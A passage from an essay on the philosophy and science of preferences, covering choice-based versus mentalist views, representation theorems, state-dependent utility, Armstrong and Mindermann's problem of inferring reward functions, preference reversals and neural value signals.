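Elliott also objects to identifying someone's preferences with what they would choose from a shorter menu. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when another cyclist comes towards him in the wrong lane. He would most like to change lanes. His second choice is to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. To test whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, we might block the other lane. But then the other cyclist can't use it either, so Karl will stop. Removing an option changed what he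 expected to happen, and so changed his preferences. A defender of the choice-based view can reply by describing the options more finely, as with the last apple, so that they specify whether the other lane is blocked.

### One preference, many mechanisms

In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, Guala thinks of preferences as dispositions to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs. This is meant to place them between choices and inner states without appealing to a best interpretation. He thinks different mechanisms can produce the same disposition, as they did in the three guests who always chose tea. The mechanism can even change within one person. In Guala's example, Tony refuses pepperoni pizza after food poisoning, first on a gut feeling, then because he remembers being ill, and eventually out of habit, but his preference stays the same.

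A functionalist would agree. But Guala also compares a car buyer with a hiring committee. The buyer looks at cars two at a time and picks the one that wins on more of three features: comfort, speed and price. The committee's three members consider candidates two at a time and decide by majority vote. In both cases, the options might rank like this:

| Feature or committee member | Best | Second | Worst |
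|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort, or Member 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Speed, or Member 2 | Z | X | Y |
| Price, or Member 3 | Y | Z | X |

X beats Y by two to one, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, so the buyer's and the committee's preferences are both circular. The buyer's are circular because he uses a mental shortcut to save effort, while the committee's are circular because of its voting rules, even if every member has thought hard. Presenting the cars differently might help the buyer, but fixing the committee's problem requires changing its rules.

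Guala agrees with defenders of the choice-based view that we can attribute a preference without knowing the mechanism behind it. Economists can therefore study the preferences of households, and biologists those of hermit crabs, which put up with more electric shocks before leaving a good shell than a poor one. He also agrees with the mentalists that preferences are real, help to explain behaviour, and depend on beliefs, so choices alone can't define them. But he calls a preference psychological only if psychology explains it, and he doubts that a single science could explain the preferences of people, committees and crabs. He thinks psychology should explain those of humans, sociology those of committees, and engineering those of robots.

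Guala admits that his disagreement with functionalists like Dietrich and List is partly about words. He seems to disagree more with Lewis and Davidson, because he doesn't require preferences to make sense. An interpreter who has to find good reasons for the committee's votes will struggle to attribute a stable set of goals to it, whereas Guala can record that its preferences form a cycle.

### Snow in London and Copenhagen

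Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that interpreters who rely on decision theory to work out what a person, Karla, believes and wants face a trilemma. Depending on the theorem they use, they get too many interpretations, require more of Karla than any ordinary person could satisfy, or need information they can't get from the physical facts. The argument assumes that there is a fact about what Karla believes.

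Jeffrey's theory allows too many interpretations. The visitor test compares the probabilities of propositions that Karla finds equally desirable. When propositions differ in desirability, her preferences fix only the product of each one's probability and desirability, where zero desirability means news that makes no difference to her. A probability of 0.6 and a desirability of 4 give the same product as 0.4 and 6, so an interpreter can sometimes swap one pair for the other if he adjusts his other numbers to match.

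Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example has Karla consider two pieces of news. One is that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and the other is the same with Copenhagen in place of London. She may be more confident of the news about Copenhagen, and yet her preferences may also fit an interpretation on which she is more confident of the news about London. (For this to happen, she has to like one prospect more than the other, perhaps because she lives in London and loves snow. If she likes them equally, every interpretation that fits her preferences agrees about which is likelier.)

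The best reply is that an interpreter has evidence beyond Karla's preferences. If Karla has seen years of weather reports, the principle of charity favours the interpretation on which she expects more snow in Copenhagen. Elliott says that Lewis never expected preferences alone to determine beliefs and desires. Lewis's later work also included principles of "humanity" for choosing between interpretations that fit someone's behaviour equally well. These principles count against attributing to anyone a basic craving for a saucer of mud, for instance.

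An interpretationist could instead deny that there is a fact about which city Karla thinks more likely to get snow. Davidson compared differences between acceptable interpretations to the difference between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. But these interpretations differ on which city she thinks more likely to get snow, while converting Fahrenheit to Centigrade never changes which of two days was warmer.

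### Acts that nobody could perform

Leonard Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function but requires much stronger conditions. For every possible consequence, Karla must rank an act that would bring it about whatever the world is like. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed that two such acts are enough, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that even two are too many. Suppose Karla believes that a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity. She would have to rank an act that has exactly the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No such act seems possible, and it would be strange if Karla needed an attitude to one to have any beliefs or desires at all.

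Elliott answers by distinguishing a decision theory from a theorem about it. Savage's conditions are sufficient for his result, but someone's preferences can fit the theory without meeting all of them. Similarly, Jeffrey's theory can describe a person who considers only finitely many propositions, although Bolker's proof requires infinitely many. Lewis also didn't think people were perfectly rational in either sense. He thought that people are modestly rational according to common sense, and that the best interpretation of them should include their ordinary mistakes.

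This reply answers the objection about impossible acts. But Savage's extra conditions made the probabilities unique, so an interpretationist who gives them up relies even more on Charity to choose between interpretations.

### If chicken, then white wine

Other decision theorists have tried to fix Jeffrey's theory by adding information. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions Karla is more confident in, and he doesn't derive these from her preferences. Richard Bradley has her rank conditionals as well as ordinary propositions. For example, she might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if it is beef. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpreter couldn't discover either kind of fact from her behaviour. If a host offered her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, her choice would show only which meal she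 prefers, not which conditional she would rather learn.

They think Charity has the same problem. To decide what Karla ought to believe, the interpreter has to know what evidence she has and what she believed before she got it, and these are facts about her mind.

Elliott replies that the interpreter doesn't need to know any of this first. A state that round objects usually cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but only if it also leads to the beliefs and behaviour we would expect from someone who had that experience. The interpreter works out experiences, beliefs and desires together, each constrained by the others and by the physical facts.

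The same goes for Karla's beliefs about her options. Robert Williams imagined someone who is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she then does. Her behaviour will always fit this interpretation, because she never sees herself as having a choice. But an ordinary life would give her no reason to believe this, so the interpreter can rule it out without first listing her options.

That seems to answer the charge of circularity, much as we can solve two equations with two unknowns without knowing either in advance. But equations can have more than one solution, and neither Lewis nor Elliott proves that an interpreter's constraints have only one. Lewis accepted some indeterminacy, for example in the confused desires of a compulsive thief, but he refused to accept that two interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly and still differ on what someone believes or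 wants. He wrote that if anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, they would have proved that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo, and it is hard to see what could count as evidence against it.

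## Whether choices single out one set of beliefs and goals

Lewis's credo that perfect interpretations never conflict is hard to test, because nobody has a complete list of the constraints on interpretation. We can test a narrower version, in which the interpreter has only an agent's choices as evidence.

Ada is about to go out and thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is a nuisance to her, and getting wet is worse:

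| | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 10 | 7 |

She leaves the umbrella at home. Suppose an economist knows this and what she would choose from any other menu, including bets on the weather. He wants to infer the numbers in the table from her choices. As with the guest's drinks, he can't determine the scale of her utilities. That ambiguity is harmless, but others may not be.

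### Another scale for belief

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that we can rescale Ada's beliefs too, as long as we also change the rule for combining them with her utilities. Replace every probability p with 9p + 1. Rain then gets 3.7, dry weather 7.3, a certainty 10 and an impossibility 1. These numbers break the laws of probability, since 3.7 and 7.3 add up to 11, while "rain or no rain" is certain and gets only 10. To use them, we weight the utilities by the new numbers, add up the results, and subtract the plain sum of the utilities:

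- Umbrella: (3.7 × 6 + 7.3 × 5) − (6 + 5) = 47.7
- No umbrella: (3.7 × 0 + 7.3 × 10) − (0 + 10) = 63

Both values are nine times the originals, because (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu. This is true of any other options too, so no choice Ada could make would be evidence for one description over the other.

Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives more examples. If we replace p with 10p and keep the ordinary rule, the value is 53 for the umbrella and 70 for no umbrella. If we replace p with 10 to the power p, we can raise each new number to the power of the utility and multiply the results. The umbrella then comes to about 200,000 and no umbrella to 10 million, so the order is the same.

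These descriptions may all be odd notation for a single state of mind. But fitting the same choices isn't enough to show that, because a description of somebody quite different fits them too.

### Bea expects rain

Bea thinks there is a 60% chance of rain, and her utilities differ from Ada's as well:

| | Rain (0.6) | Dry (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 3 | 8.75 | 5.3 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 17.5 | 7 |

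We can get from Ada to Bea by choosing new probabilities and multiplying the utilities in each kind of weather by the old probability divided by the new one. Bea thinks rain is twice as likely as Ada does, so whatever happens in the rain matters half as much to her. Her probability of dry weather is 0.4 instead of Ada's 0.7, so her utilities in dry weather are 1.75 times Ada's. These changes cancel out, leaving the expected utility of every option the same, so Ada and Bea make all the same choices.

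Ada and Bea still differ in more than notation. Bea expects rain and Ada doesn't. With an umbrella in her bag, Ada would slightly prefer it to rain (6 against 5), while Bea would much prefer it to stay dry (8.75 against 3). Neither can choose the weather, so their choices never reveal this difference.

Their responses to evidence don't distinguish them either. Suppose clouds gather, and both women think such clouds are twice as likely when rain is coming as when it isn't. The clouds double each woman's odds of rain, which raises Ada's probability from 0.3 to about 0.46 and Bea's from 0.6 to 0.75. Ada takes an umbrella when the probability is above about 0.45, and Bea when it is above about 0.74, so both go back for one.

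If Ada and Bea both came to believe that the chance of rain was 50%, Ada would take the umbrella and Bea would leave it. An economist could try to give them this belief by showing them a forecast. But if a woman takes her umbrella after seeing it, he can conclude that she has Ada's utilities only if he knows that she believed the forecast. A woman with Bea's utilities who trusted her own judgement more, and ended up believing that the chance of rain was 78%, would also have taken it.

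### What Savage assumed

A traditional way to find out what someone believes is to offer her bets. Suppose Ada thinks the probability of rain is 0.3. Winning the prize is worth 4 to her in any weather, and winning nothing is worth 0. A bet that pays if it rains is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to her, and a bet that pays if it stays dry is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. She chooses the second bet. Using Savage's theory, we can infer from her choice that she thinks dry weather is more likely.

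For Bea, the same prize is worth 2 in the rain and 7 in dry weather. She expects rain, with probability 0.6, but a bet on rain is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her and a bet on dry weather is worth 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. So she also bets on dry weather, because the prize is worth more to her when it is dry, as an ice cream might be.

Savage's theory excludes Bea's utilities because it gives each consequence the same utility in every state of the world. A preference for winning in dry weather can then only come from thinking dry weather more likely, and exactly one probability function fits Ada's choices. One of his axioms limits how tastes can vary with the weather. Roughly, it requires that replacing a worse consequence with a better one never makes an act worse. Someone who prefers ice cream to soup in the sun and soup to ice cream in the rain violates it. Bea doesn't, because we only multiplied Ada's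 utilities by a positive number in each kind of weather, which doesn't change how the prizes rank in that weather. The axiom constrains only that ranking, so it allows prizes to matter more to her in one kind of weather than in another.

Ruling Bea out therefore requires the further assumption that a prize which stays the same in every state is also worth the same to the agent in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's axioms don't imply this assumption and that it has no behavioural content. The economist may be right to make it about Ada, but he didn't learn it from her choices. Without it, infinitely many probability functions fit her choices.

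He could try describing the prizes more finely, as with the last apple, so that ice cream in the sun and ice cream in the rain are different consequences. But the bets worked by comparing the same prize in different weather, and under this description no prize can occur in both sun and rain. To compare the two consequences in both states, Ada would have to consider eating ice cream in the sun while it was raining, which is another of the impossible acts that caused problems for interpreters.

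Theorists have looked for better solutions. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) compares two sets of axioms for people whose tastes depend on the state. One relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer, but the other does. According to Baccelli's *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, the usual view is that a solution is possible only if the person can influence which state occurs. Such influence would help distinguish Ada from Bea. If each had an umbrella in her bag and could seed the clouds, Ada would do it and Bea wouldn't.

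Baccelli thinks the problem has a solution even for people with no such influence. In a paper on using bets to identify beliefs, however, he argues that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. Ada's mild hope for rain would be such a preference. A defender of the choice-based view could answer that this hope also reflects a choice, since Ada would choose rain if the weather were up to her. But a choice that nobody will ever face is hard to distinguish from a wish, and an economist could learn about it only by asking her.

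### Being representable as a maximiser

Suppose the economist somehow rules Bea out, and only one pair of probabilities and utilities fits what Ada would choose. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that this still wouldn't show that the pair describes her. A representation can fit something's behavior without being true of it, as when we represent a cash machine as a hard-working bank clerk.

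Their main example is a Sherlock Holmes who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires. His preferences somehow stay the same. He is now confident that a plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he would like her to be in danger, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. Because a representation theorem starts from his preferences, it assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before.

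A functionalist will probably say that this Holmes is impossible, because a state that has no effect on what he prefers isn't a desire. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an additional claim about how minds work. They argue that the theorem needs some such claim and that the available candidates are either unjustified or uninteresting, though they don't deny that one might be true.

One proposal is that people's preferences meet the theorem's conditions and the resulting numbers describe their minds. But people's preferences often don't meet the conditions, and people seem to fall short of maximising utility in everyday life too. Many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they enjoy a bargain more when it is a larger share of the price. But if we adjust utility like this whenever people seem not to maximise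 it, utility becomes whatever part of their preferences their beliefs don't explain, and the claim that people maximise utility becomes trivial.

We could claim only that the numbers are approximately right. But psychologists have other theories at the same level of abstraction that fit people's choices better, so Meacham and Weisberg see little reason to favour expected utility as the approximation. Or we could claim only that if someone's preferences did meet the conditions, the numbers would describe her. There is no evidence for or against this, because nobody has studied such a person. Meacham and Weisberg compare this claim to announcing that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires.

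Finally, the economist could define Ada's "utilities" as the numbers the theorem assigns her, which makes the claim true by definition. The economist then needs another reason to think these numbers have anything to do with what she wants. The definition also makes it pointless to advise anyone to maximise expected utility, since anyone who has utilities in this sense already does.

The argument works against anyone who expects the theorem alone to single out one set of beliefs and goals. A realist can reply that her claim is an inference to the best explanation, like the one Dietrich and List made when they compared preferences to quarks. Suppose Ada's choices fit the original table on hundreds of mornings. The best explanation may well be that she is fairly confident it will stay dry and dislikes getting wet. This inference doesn't depend on the theorem, and it can use other evidence, such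 as a forecast Ada has just read, much as Karla's interpreter could use her weather reports.

Meacham and Weisberg use this kind of reasoning themselves to argue that people have more or less confidence in things, so they shouldn't object to it. They would object to its conclusion about actual people, because they think expected utility theory isn't the best explanation of how people choose. The realist can still say that something in Ada plays the role of belief and something else plays the role of desire, but must be more cautious about the exact numbers.

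### Which differences are real

Being a realist also requires some view about which features of the numbers matter. Elliott holds that probabilities represent something psychologically real, which doesn't reduce to preferences and helps to cause them. He distinguishes three versions of realism and contrasts them with constructivism, the view that probabilities and utilities are only devices for describing preferences:

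| View | Descriptions equivalent to Ada's original table |
|---|---|
| Numerical realism | None of the others |
| Scalar realism | 10p |
| Structural realism | 10p, 9p + 1, and 10 to the power p |
| Constructivism | All of these, and Bea's table |

A numerical realist thinks that at most one set of numbers is correct. On this view, if 0.3 correctly represents Ada's confidence in rain, 3 is incorrect. Elliott thinks beginners often assume something like this, and that some experts do too without noticing. But if multiplying every probability by ten makes no difference to the theory, the choice between 0.3 and 3 is like the choice between metres and inches. The scalar realist accepts that the choice of scale is arbitrary, but not that anything else is.

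Elliott defends structural realism, on which we can also change the numerical format without changing what the numbers describe. Two planks measuring 2 and 3 metres reach 5 metres when laid end to end. If we instead measured a plank by 10 to the power of its length in metres, the planks would measure 100 and 1,000, and together 100,000, so we would multiply where we used to add. We would also have to rewrite any physical law that involves length, but the planks themselves would not change. In the same way, Zynda's 9p + 1 comes with a rewritten rule for combining beliefs and utilities, and Ada's state of mind stays the same.

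To stop this from making every description equivalent, Elliott requires one fixed rule for converting beliefs and another for converting utilities, so that the converted beliefs and utilities always give the same preferences as the originals. Zynda's example meets this requirement because a belief of 0.3 always becomes 3.7, whatever the person wants, and utilities stay the same. The change from Ada to Bea does not meet it, because the prize that was worth 4 to Ada in any weather is worth 2 to Bea in the rain and 7 in the dry, and no fixed rule can turn 4 into both 2 and 7.

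Attitudes to risk are a less clear case. Someone might have confidence 0.09 in rain and 0.49 in dry weather, and weight each possibility by the square root of her confidence in it. The weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so she chooses like Ada. On the usual reading, she differs from Ada in having less confidence and a distinctive attitude to risk. Elliott mentions another reading, on which her confidence and her attitude to risk together make up what the simpler theory represents as a probability of 0.3. The figure 0.09 is not just another way of writing 0.3 on either reading.

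Zynda drew a more sceptical conclusion from his own example, proposing that the only real features of Ada's beliefs are those that all the alternative representations share. Other philosophers usually take this to mean that she can think dry weather more likely than rain, but that there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that we need such facts to explain how people think. If you had to stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien, you would choose at once. You would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because your levels of confidence in those two claims are closer.

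Elliott denies that a feature must be shared by every way of measuring something to be real. The two ways of measuring planks don't share the feature that lengths add up, but it is still a fact about the planks that one is 1.5 times as long as the other. Likewise, Ada is two and a third times as confident of dry weather as of rain, though on Zynda's scale we have to subtract 1 from both numbers to get that ratio.

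That seems to deal with Zynda's rival, but not with Bea's case. Elliott's account implies that she and Ada really differ, yet it gives the economist no way to detect the difference in their choices. Elliott would accept this, because he thinks having particular beliefs takes more than having preferences that fit them.

### Wanting the opposite and failing

All the descriptions so far assume that Ada does what is best given her own beliefs and goals. Researchers who want AI systems to learn people's goals from their behaviour can't assume this, because people make mistakes. They use inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation and plays much the same role as utilities.

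In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. All the agent's biases and errors belong to the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer who knows the whole policy can work out both parts. This observer would learn nothing more by watching the agent in more environments, because the policy already covers them.

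Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for every policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is.

A planner like that is hardly a plausible hypothesis about anyone. But for every planner p there is also a planner −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. So −p combined with −R produces the same behaviour as p combined with R, and if p maximises expected utility, −p minimises it. For Ada, the reversed utilities are −6 and −5 with an umbrella and 0 and −10 without, which give expected utilities of −5.3 and −7. An agent who minimises expected utility will therefore leave the umbrella at home. On this description, getting soaked is the outcome Ada likes most, and she always chooses the option that is worse for her.

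The obvious response is to prefer the simplest hypothesis, and the paper's main result is that this doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that generates them. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Given any pair that fits, a few more lines of code recover the policy, since we only have to apply the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy.
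2. Given the policy, a few more lines build some silly pairs. One combines a planner that always follows the policy with a reward of 0 for everything. Another combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else.
3. The silly pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.

The second silly pair uses the same trick as the utility function that assigned 1 to whatever someone took from each menu.

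Reversing both parts of a pair adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one. These results depend somewhat on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair has a one-character name, but they hold for languages that can express operations such as reversal briefly. Measuring simplicity by running time as well as program length changes little.

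Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair we would find reasonable is much more complex than the silly ones. A reasonable account has to specify, for example, how much the last digits of someone's social security number affect what she will pay for chocolate, and why they affect her less when she is buying wine. It also has to specify which behaviour counts as a mistake, and people disagree with one another about this and change their own minds. The conjecture is plausible but unproven, and the problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on it.

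It isn't obvious that reversed Ada is a different person, though. Elliott doesn't discuss the case, but his test seems to count her as Ada in another notation, because one fixed rule changes the sign of every utility and leaves her beliefs and preferences the same. Perhaps −R measures how bad things are for her, and she sensibly minimises it. She can long to be soaked only if there is more to wanting than what it leads her to do. On Smith's account of desire there isn't, so she can't want the rain. If desire is a disposition to take pleasure in the prospect, she could want it, and we would have to find out how she feels about it.

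The sign of the reward function matters greatly to anyone who plans to separate the reward function from the planner. A robot that infers −R and then maximises it on Ada's behalf will try to get her wet. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how bad ignorance of the reward function can be. For any policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes that policy fall short of the best achievable result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

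### Ruling out the wrong pairs

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely. Lewis used his principles of charity and rationalization for the same purpose in interpreting Karl.

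The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each option's value. At a standard level of noise, Ada would leave her umbrella at home on about 85% of mornings like this one. A researcher can infer the gap of 1.7 between her expected utilities from the 85%, and can rule out the reversed planner because it favours worse options. But noisy rationality assumes that errors are random. If a man would hate to get wet but forgets his umbrella every morning, his choices look the same as those of a man who doesn't mind the rain.

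Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with their systematic biases, such as short-sighted planning and inconsistent discounting of the future. Their method requires a list of possible biases. One paper, submitted to a 2019 conference and described by Armstrong and Mindermann as a promising first try, didn't start from such a list. Its learned planner began close to noisy rationality and then adapted to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. That starting point was still an assumption about the agent, much like Savage's assumption about prizes.

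Looking inside an agent can provide information about its beliefs and goals that its choices don't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting as if he had them. She calls. Perhaps she wants to win his money and has worked out the odds from the cards. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Winning and losing the hand are opposite goals, but combined with these different beliefs, both lead her to call.

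Now suppose that a program makes Alice's decisions. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read the code would know which version was playing, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really tracked that chance. If Alice is human, her brain activity has no labels, so a researcher must first work out what it represents.

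## What psychology and neuroscience find behind human choices

A researcher looking for something like a utility function in Alice's brain can start with her behavior. If she has one and acts on it, her choices should be fairly consistent and shouldn't depend much on how the question is worded. The researcher can then look for brain activity that tracks how much she values her options, although neuroscientists have done much of that work on monkeys.

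### Twenty-five budgets

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested whether the choices of 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households satisfied GARP, the consistency condition in Afriat's theorem. In each of 25 rounds, participants chose a position on a budget line, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The computer then picked one account, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end it picked one round and paid a euro for every four points, so each choice was a small gamble for real money. On a line running from 100 blue points to 50 red ones, for example, a cautious person could take about 33 of each, and a bold one could take 100 blue points and no red ones.

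The efficiency index averaged 0.881, which loosely means that people wasted up to 12% of their budgets. Choi and colleagues found no violations for 269 participants (22.8%), and 45.2% scored above 0.95. They also simulated 25,000 participants who chose at random, and these averaged 0.659 and all violated GARP. This test is therefore much harder to pass by luck than the one with two budgets for tea and coffee, where eight in nine random buyers looked consistent. An earlier laboratory experiment at Berkeley used 50 budgets, and its 93 students and staff averaged 0.954.

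Someone can be perfectly consistent and still choose badly. A participant who always puts everything on red scores 1, but on the line above she gets an even chance of 50 points when she could have had an even chance of 100. To catch this, Choi and colleagues combined each participant's choices with their mirror images, in which the colours were swapped. The accounts were equally likely to count, so someone who cares only about her winnings should still look consistent in the combined set. The average score fell to 0.733.

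They also compared the original scores with household wealth. Among households with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more wealth. They conclude that the scores reflect a general ability to make good decisions. Even if they are right, the scores would measure how well people pursue their goals and give little evidence of what those goals are.

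These results are encouraging for economists who use utility to summarise choices, because a utility function summarises most people's choices fairly well. They give much less support to mentalism. Someone who splits her points evenly every time also scores 1, and she might do so because she hates risk or because she wants to get through the questionnaire. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may be consistent because they use a simple rule, in which case the ranking their choices reveal may differ from their underlying one. Violations of consistency are just as ambiguous, because a slip of the mouse can look the same as a change of mind.

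### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The Dutch participants answered the same kind of question 25 times. Lichtenstein and Slovic instead asked about the same pairs of bets in two ways, and found in 1971 that people may choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In each pair, the P-bet offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the $-bet offered a small chance of a large one.

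Suppose the P-bet is an 80% chance of £10 and the $-bet is a 20% chance of £45. A participant chooses the P-bet, but says she would sell it for no less than £7 and the $-bet for no less than £9. If her prices are accurate, she is indifferent between the $-bet and £9, prefers £9 to £7, and is indifferent between £7 and the P-bet. By transitivity she should prefer the $-bet, but she chose the P-bet, so no utility function fits both her choice and her prices.

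Economists didn't welcome this, and Grether and Plott's *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Collins and James (2015) recount that the reversals persisted through every change Grether and Plott made to the method. By Grether and Plott's measure, real incentives made the effect stronger, though later researchers have questioned that measure.

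Preference reversals could result from the way experimenters elicit prices. They usually use a procedure devised by Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak. The participant names the lowest price at which she would sell a bet, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. She sells at the drawn price if it is at least as high as hers, and otherwise she plays the bet. Someone who maximises expected utility does best by naming the price at which she is indifferent between selling and playing, but someone who violates the independence condition may not. A reversal might therefore show that her preferences violate independence, even if they are transitive. That would still be evidence against her having an expected utility function in her head.

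Random mistakes explain some reversals. But if people were just careless, we would expect them to reverse in the other direction about as often, choosing the $-bet and putting a higher price on the P-bet. In the classic experiments, they do this much less. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the two kinds of reversal have become about equally common. James Cox and Grether also reduced the number of reversals in 1996. Experience seems to help, but it isn't obvious whether it helps people express a preference they already had or leads them to form one.

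### Preferences made when someone asks

Many psychologists favour the second answer, and say that people construct preferences when they need them. On this view, people asked to price a bet focus on the size of the prize, while people choosing between two bets focus more on the chance of winning.

Similar things happen with goods more familiar than bets. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it for each amount. Both groups could leave with the same things, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. They also describe a study in which workers chose a free snack for delivery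 a week later. Whatever time of day the snack was due to arrive, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier.

Bernheim, an economist who has written extensively about inconsistent choices and welfare, thinks the idea of constructed preference is probably right. At a given moment he may be worried about money, pleased with his work, enjoying a glass of wine and annoyed by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well things are going. He weighs these feelings against one another only when he has to choose or answer a question, and the weights can depend on the circumstances. If his choices are usually consistent, that may only be because he weighs the feelings in a similar way each time. He calls "true preferences" useful fictions for describing behaviour.

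This is a problem for the view that people already have a complete ranking in mind, but a preference formed on the spot is still a mental state and can still cause a choice. It is less of a problem for the view that preferences result from weighing a few desires. Suppose the commuter's desire for coffee usually has strength 3 and her desire for punctuality strength 5, but the smell of coffee raises the first to 6. She now stops for coffee, though she wants the same two things as before. A record of her choices on other mornings would still be accurate about those mornings. So a mentalist can keep this view but can't treat the strengths of desires as fixed.

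The choice-based view can accommodate this difference by treating "the mug, when choosing" and "the mug, when selling" as different options. But then the economist can't use the choosers' $3.12 to predict what price a seller will demand, or what value anyone will give when the question is put a third way. Interpretationists can accept that there is no fact about exactly what the mug is worth to a student, much as Lewis accepted some indeterminacy in a compulsive thief's desires.

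### Neurons that track value

Neuroscientists have looked more directly for a quantity that works like utility. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from single neurons in a brain region just above the eyes while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. They inferred the relative value of the juices from these choices. If a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice over two of apple, chooses four of apple over one of grape, and is indifferent between one of grape and three of apple, then a drop of grape is worth three of apple to it.

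They found neurons of three kinds:

- Offer value cells responded to the value of one of the juices on offer.
- Chosen juice cells responded to which juice the monkey took.
- Chosen value cells responded to the value of whatever it took.

In the example, a chosen value cell would respond equally to one drop of grape and three drops of apple. A cell that tracked volume or taste would respond differently to the two. The experimenters inferred the relative values from the monkeys' choices, so these recordings depend on revealed preference and don't replace it. But they show that a number inferred from behaviour can correspond to something in the brain, although a utility function doesn't have to.

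Later experiments tested whether this activity changes with the animal's preferences and affects its choices. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, let monkeys consume rewards until they were more sated on some than on others. The neurons' responses changed in line with the monkeys' choices. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to switch off a corresponding region in mice. The relative value the mice placed on the juices then changed erratically, and their choices became more variable. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* also cites electrical stimulation experiments that causally link the offer values in this region to choices. Together, these experiments are about the best evidence available that something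 like utility passes the first working test, that it helps to cause the choice.

It is less clear whether the neurons use a common scale. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, found that the value signal for a juice didn't depend on which other juice was available. A utility function requires this independence, which the polite guest with her last apple seemed to violate. However, the cells adjust to the range of recent offers. Two drops of grape juice give an offer value cell its largest response when offers range from zero to two drops, but raise its firing only about a fifth as much when offers range up to ten.

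If the monkey's brain only compared firing rates, widening the range of grape offers would make every grape offer look worse, and the monkey would choose apple more often. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* tested this and reports that changing the range did not change preferences, so some later step in the decision must correct for it. A firing rate, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility numbers, has no fixed unit, so we can't tell from it how much a monkey values two drops without knowing what else the monkey has recently had to choose from.

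Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv raised a more basic objection in 2021, arguing that brains may not, by default, represent value on a common scale at all. An animal could learn directly what to do in each situation, and some of its neurons would still show activity that correlates with value. The causal experiments are strong evidence that the region matters for juice choices, but switching it off would also make choices erratic if the region tracked which situation the animal is in.

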